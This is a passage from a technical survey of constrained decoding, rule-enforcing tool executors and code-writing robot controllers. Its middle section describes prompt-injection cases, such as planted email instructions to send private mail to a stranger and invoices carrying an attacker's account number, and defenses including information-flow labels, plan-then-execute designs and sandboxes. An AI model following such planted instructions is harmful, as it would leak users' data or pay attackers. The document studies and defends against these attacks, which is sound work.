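| `eight` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `about` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

"Eight" is the right answer in the wrong form, so masking removes it. The number 20 is wrong but well-formed, so its probability rises along with that of 8. With *w* for the text so far, *v* for a possible next token and *P* for the model's probabilities, the rule is

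*P*ₘₐₛₖ(*v* | *w*) = *P*(*v* | *w*) / *Z*(*w*) if *v* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where *Z*(*w*) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.80 in this case.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary parser cannot do this job because it can only check complete texts. The text `{"amount": 2` is unfinished but not wrong, so the checker has to determine whether some continuation would make it valid. If the software adds only tokens that keep a valid continuation possible, and allows the end token only when the text is complete, every output that ends normally is valid. An output that reaches a length limit can still be incomplete.

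Tokens also don't match the symbols of a grammar one to one, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies as the main complication in building these checkers. For example, one language for logic solvers has operators named `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. If the model writes `b` and then `v`, all three are still possible, and the checker has to keep track of them.

### From PICARD to current engines

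Two early systems were PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) and Synchromesh (2022). *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) compares how they worked. PICARD checked only the model's most probable tokens. Synchromesh tested the whole vocabulary at every step, which is too slow for current models.

Newer engines do much of this work in advance. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to unconstrained writing for Java, Go, Python and JSON, a common text format for labelled data. Two widely used programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, include the engine XGrammar, and SGLang also includes the engine Outlines. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted XGrammar for agents, which may need to switch between free text and several kinds of tool call within one output.

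Masking requires access to the model's probabilities, so people who use a company's model over the internet depend on the company to do it. OpenAI and others now offer this as "structured outputs". *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that the companies' engines accepted fewer kinds of schema than open-source ones but complied very reliably with those they accepted.

### Schemas, grammars and types

The rules can take several forms. A JSON schema lists the fields an output must have and the values each can take, such as a whole number from 0 to 50. A context-free grammar has rules that can refer to themselves, so it can describe nested brackets or nested queries.

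Neither can express all the rules of a programming language. Whether a variable can appear at some point in a program depends on what the program declared earlier and on the variable's *type*, which is the kind of value it holds. Mündler and colleagues built a checker for these rules in TypeScript, a common language for web software. In one of their examples, the variable `num` holds a number, the function `parseInt` expects text, and the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`. These are five ways to continue:

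| Continuation | Obeys the grammar? | Obeys the type rules? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | No | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Yes | No | The program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | Yes | No | A number cannot be run as a function |
| `, 10)` | Yes | No | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Yes | Yes | This turns the number into text |

The model CodeLlama 34B chose the fourth without the type rules and the fifth with them. To allow `.toString()`, the checker had to search for a chain of operations that turns a number into text.

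In these tests, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were grammar errors. The type checker more than halved the number of compilation errors. The share of programs that did what the task required rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% of its earlier value, because a program can follow every type rule and still compute the wrong thing.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking accounts for whether a valid ending exists, but not for how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose an output can open with A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of what it would write after A is grammatical. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and everything it would write after B is grammatical. Both openings are allowed, so the software picks A 90% of the time and then forces the model into one of A's rare valid endings.

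If the model instead wrote freely and the software threw away every malformed output, each attempt would yield A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B with probability 0.1. A would then make up 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of the valid outputs.

| Method | Valid, opens with A | Valid, opens with B | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes freely | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Masking at each step | 90% | 10% | 0% |
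| The model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |

If the right answer starts with B, masking produces it no more often than unconstrained generation does. It only replaces malformed outputs, which a parser would catch, with well-formed outputs that are wrong.

*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims for the last row. As *AdapTrack* (2025) puts the goal in symbols, any two valid outputs should keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. This requires multiplying each token's probability by a second factor:

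*P*ₐₗᵢgₙₑd(*v* | *w*) is proportional to *P*(*v* | *w*) × *c*(*w*, *v*)

Here *c* is the chance that the model, writing freely after *v*, would end up with a valid output. In the example, *c* is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. This gives 0.009 and 0.1, which rescale to the 8% and 92% in the table.

Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so researchers approximate it or avoid it. Discarding malformed outputs gives the right distribution but can take far too long. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for test files in a strict format, 2 of 500 were valid. ASAp, a 2024 method, starts with overestimates of *c* and lowers them whenever an attempt reaches a dead end, but it may need thousands of attempts. The 2025 paper's method starts with an output generated under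 the mask, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending, also under the mask. The software then keeps the old or the new version by a rule that favours the one to which the model assigns higher probability. Repeating these steps brings the results closer to the right distribution.

These methods repeat their work for every request. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor of *c* once for each grammar, using 1,000 outputs that the model wrote freely. The results were four to five times closer to the target distribution than those of masking, on a standard measure of difference, and took at most 25% longer to produce. The predictor can be wrong, but it only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the parser already allows, so its errors cannot produce a malformed output. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself while the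 mask is active, rewarding good complete outputs.

Alignment in this sense restores the relative probabilities that the model assigns to valid outputs. A model that assigns a higher probability to 20 than to 8 will still usually output 20.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a structured format. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.6% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K in free text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a structured format, and 91.7% when OpenAI's software enforced a JSON schema. But when the task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN, the model scored 86.1% with the enforced schema and 83.1% in free text. Structured formats also often helped with classification, where a model picks from a fixed list.

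Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In an older JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field on the letters task, so it answered before it had reasoned.

Replying for the structured-generation company .txt in *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison used different prompts. One prompt for structured output told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. After Kurt rewrote the prompts for Llama 3 8B, structured output scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the letters task had only 150 questions, but the original prompt was clearly flawed.

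Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that some grammars limit reasoning. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step, without writing intermediate results. Under standard assumptions, no model of the usual design can then solve certain problems, such as determining whether a route exists between two points in any given network of one-way streets. Their remedy is a grammar that allows free reasoning followed by a constrained answer. They prompt the model to put its formal expressions between the marks `<<` and `>>`, and their system, also called CRANE, applies the mask only there.

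FOLIO is a set of expert-written logic puzzles that models translate for the solver Prover9. Llama 3.1 8B got 32.0% of them right with free reasoning and no mask, 39.4% with a mask throughout, and 46.3% with CRANE. The mask alone helped because Prover9 could run 86% of the masked translations, compared with only 57% of the unmasked ones.

By 2026, researchers were trying to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found these averages for six openly available models on mathematics, science and logic questions:

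| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced by masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from the request, and masking added little. Two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its score on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when a grammar forced it to write XML. The grammar allowed it to write placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

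*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its tests, mentioning the format lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and most of the damage came from masking at steps where the model gave the allowed tokens little probability. The two findings may be compatible if masking has little effect on models that would mostly have followed the format anyway. Both works recommend letting the model answer freely and producing the structured version afterwards. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this raised scores by 6.8 points on average.

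Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking the final answer cannot lower the chance that it is right, provided that the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the right answer. The proof counts a malformed answer as wrong. Lee and colleagues instead tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, so masking could improve their scores less. The proof holds in the example with A and B because B's chance stays at 10%, but it does not rule out the many well-formed wrong answers.

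Nguyen and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from rules about content, such as requiring exactly four letters in the task with four names. Rules about reasoning were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), one model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when it had to review its own answers in a fixed structure, though the drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059).

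### What the choice of grammar controls

Masking guarantees that the executor never receives a malformed artifact, provided that the grammar matches what the executor accepts, the engine has no bugs and the model finishes within its length limit. A well-formed artifact can still be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues show a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle, written by a model whose output was constrained by a grammar. If a five-hour hire includes two free hours, and the first paid hour costs $10 and each later hour $20, the right price is $50, but the model's formula also charges for the free hours and gives $90.

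*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap in models that copy facts from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, so a system that checked only the schema would have accepted nearly all of its records. But only 79.8% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its records were right in every field. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong when the answer key had "American", and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

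A grammar gives engineers more control when it leaves things out. If a grammar for database queries has rules for reading records but none for deleting them, the model cannot write a deletion, whatever the prompt contains. If the schema for a refund allows amounts from 0 to 50, the model cannot write 500. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, because the model may ignore it or other text may override it. (What a permitted tool call sets off still depends on the executor.)

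How much this rules out depends on how narrow the grammar is. A grammar for all of Python excludes text that isn't Python, but it still allows programs that delete files or send messages. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints help most when the language they allow closely matches the language the task requires, and that small models then gain more than large ones. Engineers can also build a grammar from the details of a request. For their arithmetic problems, Banerjee and colleagues allowed only variables that appeared in the question. This stops a model from inventing a variable, but not from using the wrong one. To exclude every wrong amount for Olivia's bagels, whoever writes the grammar would have to work out the correct amount, 8, in advance.

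A narrow grammar can also exclude the right answer. If a customer is owed $60 and the schema allows at most $50, the model has to write a wrong amount, which the executor receives as valid. The blog post *structured outputs create false confidence*, by the software company BoundaryML, gives the example of a user who submits a picture of an elephant to a system that uses a schema for receipts. An unconstrained model could write that the picture shows no receipt, but the schema has no field for this, so the model has to fill in a shop, some items and a total. Engineers can add a "not a receipt" option to the schema, but they have to anticipate the need for it, and the model still has to choose it.

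## Tool calls and executors that enforce rules

A tool call that fits its schema can still pay the wrong bill, email the wrong person or delete the wrong file, so engineers often have ordinary code check each call before it runs.

### One tool call

Suppose that a company uses a model to approve invoices. Its engineers describe a tool to the model by giving its name, `approve_invoice`, a sentence about when to use it, and a schema with two fields, the vendor and the amount in dollars. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides such an exchange into five steps. With a check added, an invoice for $900 from a vendor named Acme goes through six:

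| Step | What carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request and the tool description | The company's application | "Approve this invoice", with the invoice attached |
| Write a call | The model | `approve_invoice("Acme", 900)` |
| Check the call | The application | It fits the schema and breaks no rule |
| Run the call | The accounting software | Acme receives $900 |
| Return the result | The application | "Paid" |
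| Write a reply or another call | The model | "I have approved the Acme invoice." |

Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of work in one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model gets the tool's schema and results, but not the code behind it. With R for the rules and the other letters as before,

*y* = E(*a*) if R(*a*) allows the call, and an error message otherwise

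The rules take in only the call, so they hold whatever the model intended but cannot establish whether the call matches the request.

Engineers can also reduce the number of values the model has to fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for values the application already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the application can add the order number to a refund call itself, so the model can't get it wrong.

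### Prompt injection

Much of the work on rule-enforcing executors responds to *prompt injection*, rather than to the mistakes models make on ordinary requests. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. This can work because a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from information.

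*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send private mail to a stranger. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and filter them out where they can, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

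An attack can work without an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, so an assistant can take exactly the steps the user wanted and still pay the attacker.

An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that engineers should expect attackers to fool the model sometimes, and should check its actions rather than rely on its judgement. Recognizing every disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. The article also says the check should be ordinary code, because the same text could fool a second model.

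### A procurement agent with a spending cap

O'Reilly illustrates this with an agent that approves invoices. The executor rejects any invoice that is above $50,000 or from a vendor missing from an approved registry, and it sends invoices above $10,000 to a person for review. (A later section covers how carefully people review them.) The first call below comes from the article, and the others show how the same rules apply to other calls the agent might make.

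| Call | Circumstances | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| `approve_invoice("Acme", 1200000)` | An attacker's text misled the model | Rejects it and notifies a person |
| `approve_invoice("Apex", 900)` | Apex is not in the registry | Rejects it |
| `approve_invoice("Acme", 30000)` | The invoice is genuine | Holds it for review |
| `approve_invoice("Acme", 9000)` | The invoice was for $900 | Pays $8,100 too much |
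| `approve_invoice("Acme", 900)` | The company has already paid it | Pays it again |

If the checking code works, no single call can pay more than $10,000 without a person's approval, or pay anything to an unlisted vendor. But the executor lets the $9,000 call through even though it lacks translation fidelity, because the call is well-formed, the vendor is approved, and the amount is under the limit.

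O'Reilly recommends comparing a proposed payment with the company's own records instead of trusting the amount in an email. The comparison would stop the $9,000 payment if the records show an order for $900, but it would not prevent payment for chairs that never arrived unless somebody also records deliveries.

An executor needs a record of earlier calls to catch a repeated payment. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) discusses an agent with permission to buy one item. If the shop's reply does not arrive in time, the agent may try again and buy two. Two helper agents that are each allowed to buy one item can also exceed the overall limit while staying within their individual limits.

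Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent must reserve part of the limit before it buys, and an identification number that stays the same when an agent retries. Conventional software has long used both methods. They work less well with a model, because it may change its plan when it gets no reply, and its next attempt then no longer looks like a repeat.

### Single calls, plans and programs

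In the usual loop, the model chooses each tool call only after reading the previous result, so checking calls one by one doesn't reveal which calls will follow. Hu and colleagues trace this loop to ReAct, a 2022 method, and note that a later method, ReWOO, separated planning from execution to reduce the overhead. This separation also turned out to be useful for security.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". A model could write this program for it:

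```
events = read_calendar("today")
text = ask_model("List these events", events)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", text)
```

The three ways of organizing the work reveal different amounts before anything happens:

| What the model writes first | What a person or checker can examine in advance |
|---|---|
| One call, `read_calendar("today")` | Only that the agent will read the calendar |
| A fixed plan to read the calendar and email John Doe | The tools, their order and the recipient |
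| The whole program | Also how data passes between steps, and any branches and loops |

In a tool-call loop, an attacker's instruction in a calendar entry can influence every later choice the model makes. If the model writes a plan or program first, the instruction cannot add a step or change the email's recipient, because the model chose both before anything read the calendar. The instruction can still change the text of the email, which nobody can inspect in advance because it has not been written yet.

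Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, but creating a calendar event only if one of those emails proposes a meeting depends on what the emails say. They sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant work, and found that the right calls depended on the data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of tasks in banking and in the messaging service Slack.

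A program can handle the meeting request with an "if" statement, and a checker can examine both branches before the program runs. A request to complete whatever is on today's to-do list is harder, because nobody knows which tools it needs until the list has been read.

Unlike a list of tool calls, a program can do things besides call tools, so executors often run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that gives the code access only to specified files and network connections. This limits the damage from code that the rules don't cover.

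### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend six patterns, including plan-then-execute and code-then-execute. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The most restrictive pattern makes the model an action selector, which picks from a fixed menu of actions and never receives their results. A customer-service chatbot could work this way if it only had to send people to their latest order or the password page. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call handles each document and returns a very limited output. If the task is to find this month's invoices, for example, each call returns only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice. Context minimization removes the user's message from the model's context once the system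 has turned it into a database query, for example, so that the message cannot affect the wording of the answer.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the second model's output under a name such as `VAR1`, and the planning model can pass `VAR1` to a tool without seeing what it contains. In a blog post, Willison (2025) credits CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with improving on this idea by having the planning model write a program, so that software can analyse how data flows through it.

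### Tracking where data came from

None of these separations stops a correctly planned payment from using an attacker's account number. *Information-flow control* addresses this by attaching labels to data. An integrity label records whether a value comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it. When a step combines several values, the result takes the strictest of their labels:

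*L*(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ)

Here *L* is the label and ⊔ means "the strictest of". In Girrens and Wang's system, a summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too, even if a model wrote it. If untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, the steps in that branch inherit that data's label.

Each tool has a policy on the labels it accepts. A payment tool might require a trusted account number but allow any text in the reference line. The executor checks the labels against the policy, so it does not have to judge whether an email looks suspicious.

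Strict labels would rule out many useful tasks, so designers build in exceptions. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, hides untrusted results from the planning model behind variable names. For the meeting request, a separate model without tools can read the emails and answer only yes or no. A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, because a yes or no leaves almost no room for an instruction. The answer can still be wrong, and a mistaken yes would lead the agent to create an event that nobody proposed.

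### Abstract-Concrete-Execute

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) combines advance planning, flow checks and sandboxes. Its architecture, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, also covers a risk that the other designs mostly leave aside. An agent's tools often come from outside developers, and a dishonest developer can write a tool description that influences the planning model before any tool has run.

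In the abstract phase, a model therefore receives only the user's request and, optionally, background from a trusted source. It invents tools for the task and writes a plan that uses them. For "Email file.txt to johndoe@gmail.com", it might invent `FileReader` and `EmailSender`, each with a description and specified inputs and outputs. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, which simplifies the later analysis.

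In the concrete phase, the system looks for installed apps that can do what the invented tools are supposed to do. It first discards apps with dissimilar descriptions. A model then judges each remaining pair of invented tool and app separately, so that one app's description cannot talk the model out of using another app. Software then traces the labels through the whole plan before anything runs. Li and colleagues give this example of a plan that fails:

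| Line of the plan | What the checker works out |
|---|---|
| `data = load_bank_details()` | `data` now has the label "financial" |
| `send_email(content=data)` | The email app may receive only "personal" data, so the plan breaks the policy |

If no choice of apps satisfies the policy, the system stops with an error message. Otherwise the execution phase runs the plan, with each app in its own sandbox and a central program passing data between the apps.

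Li and colleagues tested the design on 1,054 prompt-injection cases, and no attacker's app ran. The system used the right app in 60% to 85% of these cases, depending on the model. In a separate test of multi-step tool use, GPT-4.1 got between 80% and 95% of the final results right. Li and colleagues did not run the same models without the safeguards, so these figures do not show how many tasks fail because of them.

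The flow check examines the plan and the labels. If the abstract planner misinterprets the request and produces a plan that emails the wrong file, the plan still passes as long as the email app is allowed to receive files of that kind.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues did measure the cost. They ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, once with an ordinary tool-call loop and once with FIDES, and switched the policy checks on and off. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

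| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary loop, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary loop and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged. The checks halved the number of tasks the ordinary loop completed, and hiding untrusted data recovered only part of that loss.

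Some of the loss comes from the model and should shrink as models improve. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a later, stronger OpenAI model. The rest comes from the policy. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. A flow check can't distinguish a genuine bill in an untrusted file from a forged one, so it blocks both.

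Girrens and Wang found a similar tradeoff in 2026 with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Their system writes a complete plan before any tool runs, which alone stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. Adding flow checks stopped those four but lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks the system completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted results to sensitive tools.

That comparison probably understates the value of the checks, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly rely on planted instructions, which have little effect on a planner that never reads them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and a newer system resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off. Flow checks matter most against attacks that plant false values, such as account numbers, and Girrens and Wang call for better tests of such attacks.

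They also built their own version of abstract planning, which completed only 14.1% of tasks even without flow checks. About three-quarters of the attempts ended because the system could not match an invented tool to an installed one. Li and colleagues had much better results with a different benchmark and different models, so planning without a list of tools seems to hurt performance much more in some settings than in others.

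Enforcing rules can leave an agent's task completion unchanged. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), flow policies blocked every attempt to send out secret data, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. However, the test had only one such task and five trials per setup.

Labels are harder to use when agents share work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents in which each agent keeps the strictest label of anything it has received. Sensitive labels spread to more and more of the work, an effect known as label creep. Routing messages through a central agent increased label creep. Direct connections between agents reduced it but added links to monitor. Even the best arrangement did not prevent it, so they conclude that such systems need ways to remove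 labels safely. When a policy blocks a call, the system in *APPA* (2026) offers the agent permitted ways to continue, such as examining untrusted data in a separate branch that cannot affect the main task.

### Writing the rules and keeping them current

An executor enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. Girrens and Wang note that a wrong policy can block safe work or allow unsafe work, and their guarantees assume the policies are correct.

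Writing rules for every task by hand would be slow. *Environment Steering* (2026) used a language model to draft them. For a request to summarize a patient's recent visit, the model wrote one rule that checks the answer against a list of forbidden content and another that forbids mentioning other patients. The researchers corrected the first ten sets of rules by hand and used some of them as examples for the rest. Translating a task into rules carries the same risk of error as any other translation, and the researchers acknowledge that some rules may be too strict and others missing. They report that the rules nevertheless improved both safety and task completion.

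A correct rule can also become too broad before it reaches the executor. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a general permission to send email. The mail service receives only that permission, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require the runtime controls to allow only actions that the approved policy allows.

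Rules go out of date as well. A tool may start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and fields stay the same. O'Reilly reports that in 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for business agents, that could expose customer data. The platform's list of trusted destinations still included an expired web domain. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool carry a description of everything it can read, send and change. Software could then compare a new version of the tool with existing permissions, though somebody would have to keep the descriptions accurate too.

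### Agents that do many kinds of work

The procurement agent has one job, so its rules can be narrow. O'Reilly contrasts it with a coding agent asked to summarize a file, write code, run it and query company data in a single session. A permission list that covers all four tasks gives the agent far more access than any one task needs.

The article proposes attaching permissions to actions instead of agents. The executor would approve reading a document automatically, but grant access to the company's data only for a particular query and withdraw it afterwards. This limits what the agent can access, but a sandbox is still needed to control what its code does when it runs.

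Zhou and Zhang suggest choosing plans with permissions in mind. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that a plan *π* needs and *G* is the set that the user has granted, the system should look for a plan good enough for the task with

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

An agent that has to analyse confidential records might process them on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. Both plans might produce an adequate report, but the first needs less access. If no plan fits the existing permissions, the system can ask the user to grant the specific one it needs.

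Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and they recommend building agents for narrower purposes. In their safest design for a software engineering agent, the agent never directly reads documentation from outside sources. A separate model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, so the agent has to write its code without the original's explanations and examples.

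## Programs as robot controllers

A language model can also write programs that move a robot. The executor then includes motors and a gripper, and the outcome depends on physical facts that are not in the program, such as how slippery a can is. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because correcting the program and running it again does not repair a glass the robot has broken.

### Code as Policies

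In robotics, a *policy* is whatever determines a robot's next action from its goal and its sensor readings. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the model Codex write policies in Python. Their prompt names some functions for perceiving and moving things, then gives examples in which a command appears as a comment with the matching code below it. The user's command goes at the end as one more comment, and Codex continues with code. For "move the red block a bit to the right", it wrote this program, shown here with shorter names:

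```
target = position('red block') + [0.1, 0]
place('red block', target)
```

Distances are in metres, so the block should move 10 centimetres. One of the examples moves a bowl "toward the left" by 30 centimetres, and Codex evidently picked a smaller number to suit "a bit". On a real robot arm, a program like this becomes movement as follows (the positions are invented):

| Step | What carries it out | Result |
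|---|---|---|
| Find the red block in the camera image | MDETR, a learned object detector | An outline of the block |
| Turn the outline into a position on the table | Ordinary code, using a depth camera | (0.20, 0.35) |
| Add [0.1, 0] | Python | (0.30, 0.35) |
| Move the block there | A routine that engineers wrote | The arm lowers a suction cup until it touches the block, then carries the block to the new position and releases it |

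Codex chose speeds in the same way. It set a speed of 0.1 for "move rightwards until you see the apple". When the next command was to do it again "but faster", to the left and with a banana, it set 0.2. The command doesn't determine that number. A reader can see the speed in the program, but can't tell from it whether Codex would choose the same speed for a robot carrying hot coffee.

A program can also call functions that do not exist yet. In one example, Codex called an undefined function to select the blocks above a certain size. The system searches each program for undefined functions and prompts Codex to write them, then searches the new functions in the same way. Codex eventually wrote a function that computes an object's area from the corners of the box around it, and an existing perception function could supply those corners.

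Before running a program, the system rejects import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to two Python functions that run text as code. These checks protect the computer, but they would not stop a program that swings the arm dangerously fast.

Liang and colleagues tested the coding separately from the robots, on 37 problems such as finding the closest point in a set. The best Codex model passed 95% of them when it could leave functions to define later, and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. They also measured success at moving blocks and bowls in a simulator, with 50 trials per task, and compared the programs with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations:

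| Test conditions | Multi-step tasks: CLIPort | Multi-step tasks: programs | Spatial tasks: CLIPort | Spatial tasks: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and instructions | 78.8% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| New objects or places | 36.8% | 97.6% | 0% | 73.3% |
| New instructions as well | 0% | 80.0% | 0.01% | 62.0% |

The trained network was better only at spatial tasks from its training, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. Physical robots also drew on a whiteboard, rearranged toys and worked in a kitchen, but these were demonstrations without success rates.

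### Skills, rewards, behaviour trees and end-to-end models

Earlier systems such as SayCan had a language model choose from a fixed set of skills. The choice depends on the model's judgment of which skill would help and on a learned estimate of what the robot can do in its current situation. The plan is a short list that anyone can read, and the robot cannot do anything outside the fixed set. However, each skill may itself be a neural network, and moving a can "a bit right" requires a skill for that. Liang and colleagues had a language model write programs instead, partly to avoid collecting data and training again for every new skill.

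A *behaviour tree* arranges checks and actions in branches, which a designed component goes through repeatedly. With a tree for fetching a can, the robot might carry the can if it is in the gripper, grasp it if it is visible but not yet held, and otherwise search for it. A reader can see what the robot will attempt in each situation. In their survey of systems built around code, Fu and colleagues count behaviour trees among the programs that models write for acting.

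Models can also write *reward functions*, which score behaviour instead of producing it. A reward function for lifting a cube might add points for height and subtract points for squeezing too hard. Reinforcement learning then trains a network to control the robot and score well. People can read the reward function but not the network, which may score well in a way that nobody intended. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with training the language model itself to write better robot programs.

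A *vision-language-action model* has no readable program at all. With *o*ₜ for the sensor readings at time *t*, *u*ₜ for the movement command and the other letters as before, a robot program works like this:

*a* = M(*q*)

*u*ₜ = E(*a*, *o*ₜ)

A vision-language-action model instead computes each movement directly:

*u*ₜ = M(*q*, *o*ₜ)

OpenVLA, one such model, learned from 970,000 recordings of robots at work. Fu and colleagues credit these models with impressive results on tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as folding shirts, and are very hard to describe as a series of positions. But according to *LexiconVLA* (2026), behaviours that several tasks share stay implicit in the weights, where people can't easily call them up separately. It also cites evidence that high scores can come from memorized movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a test for this that keeps the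 scene the same but replaces a noun in the instruction, or the whole instruction. If the robot moves as before, it is responding to the scene and not to the instruction.

### Direct comparisons

LIBERO-PRO is a set of simulated table-top tasks that exposes such memorization. It swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction, for example from putting a moka pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CaAP*, compared twelve vision-language-action models with systems that write code, including ASPIRE, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented in *ASPIRE*. These are some of the averages over 60 tasks:

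| System | What controls the robot | Practice runs per altered task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | None | 13.2% |
| Continuous Reasoning | Vision-language-action model | None | 43.6% |
| CaP-Agent0 | Code | None | 18.0% |
| CaAP | Code | None | 49.6% |
| CaAP | Code | 34 | 73.1% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 204 | 61.7% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | Code | 176 | 98.9% |

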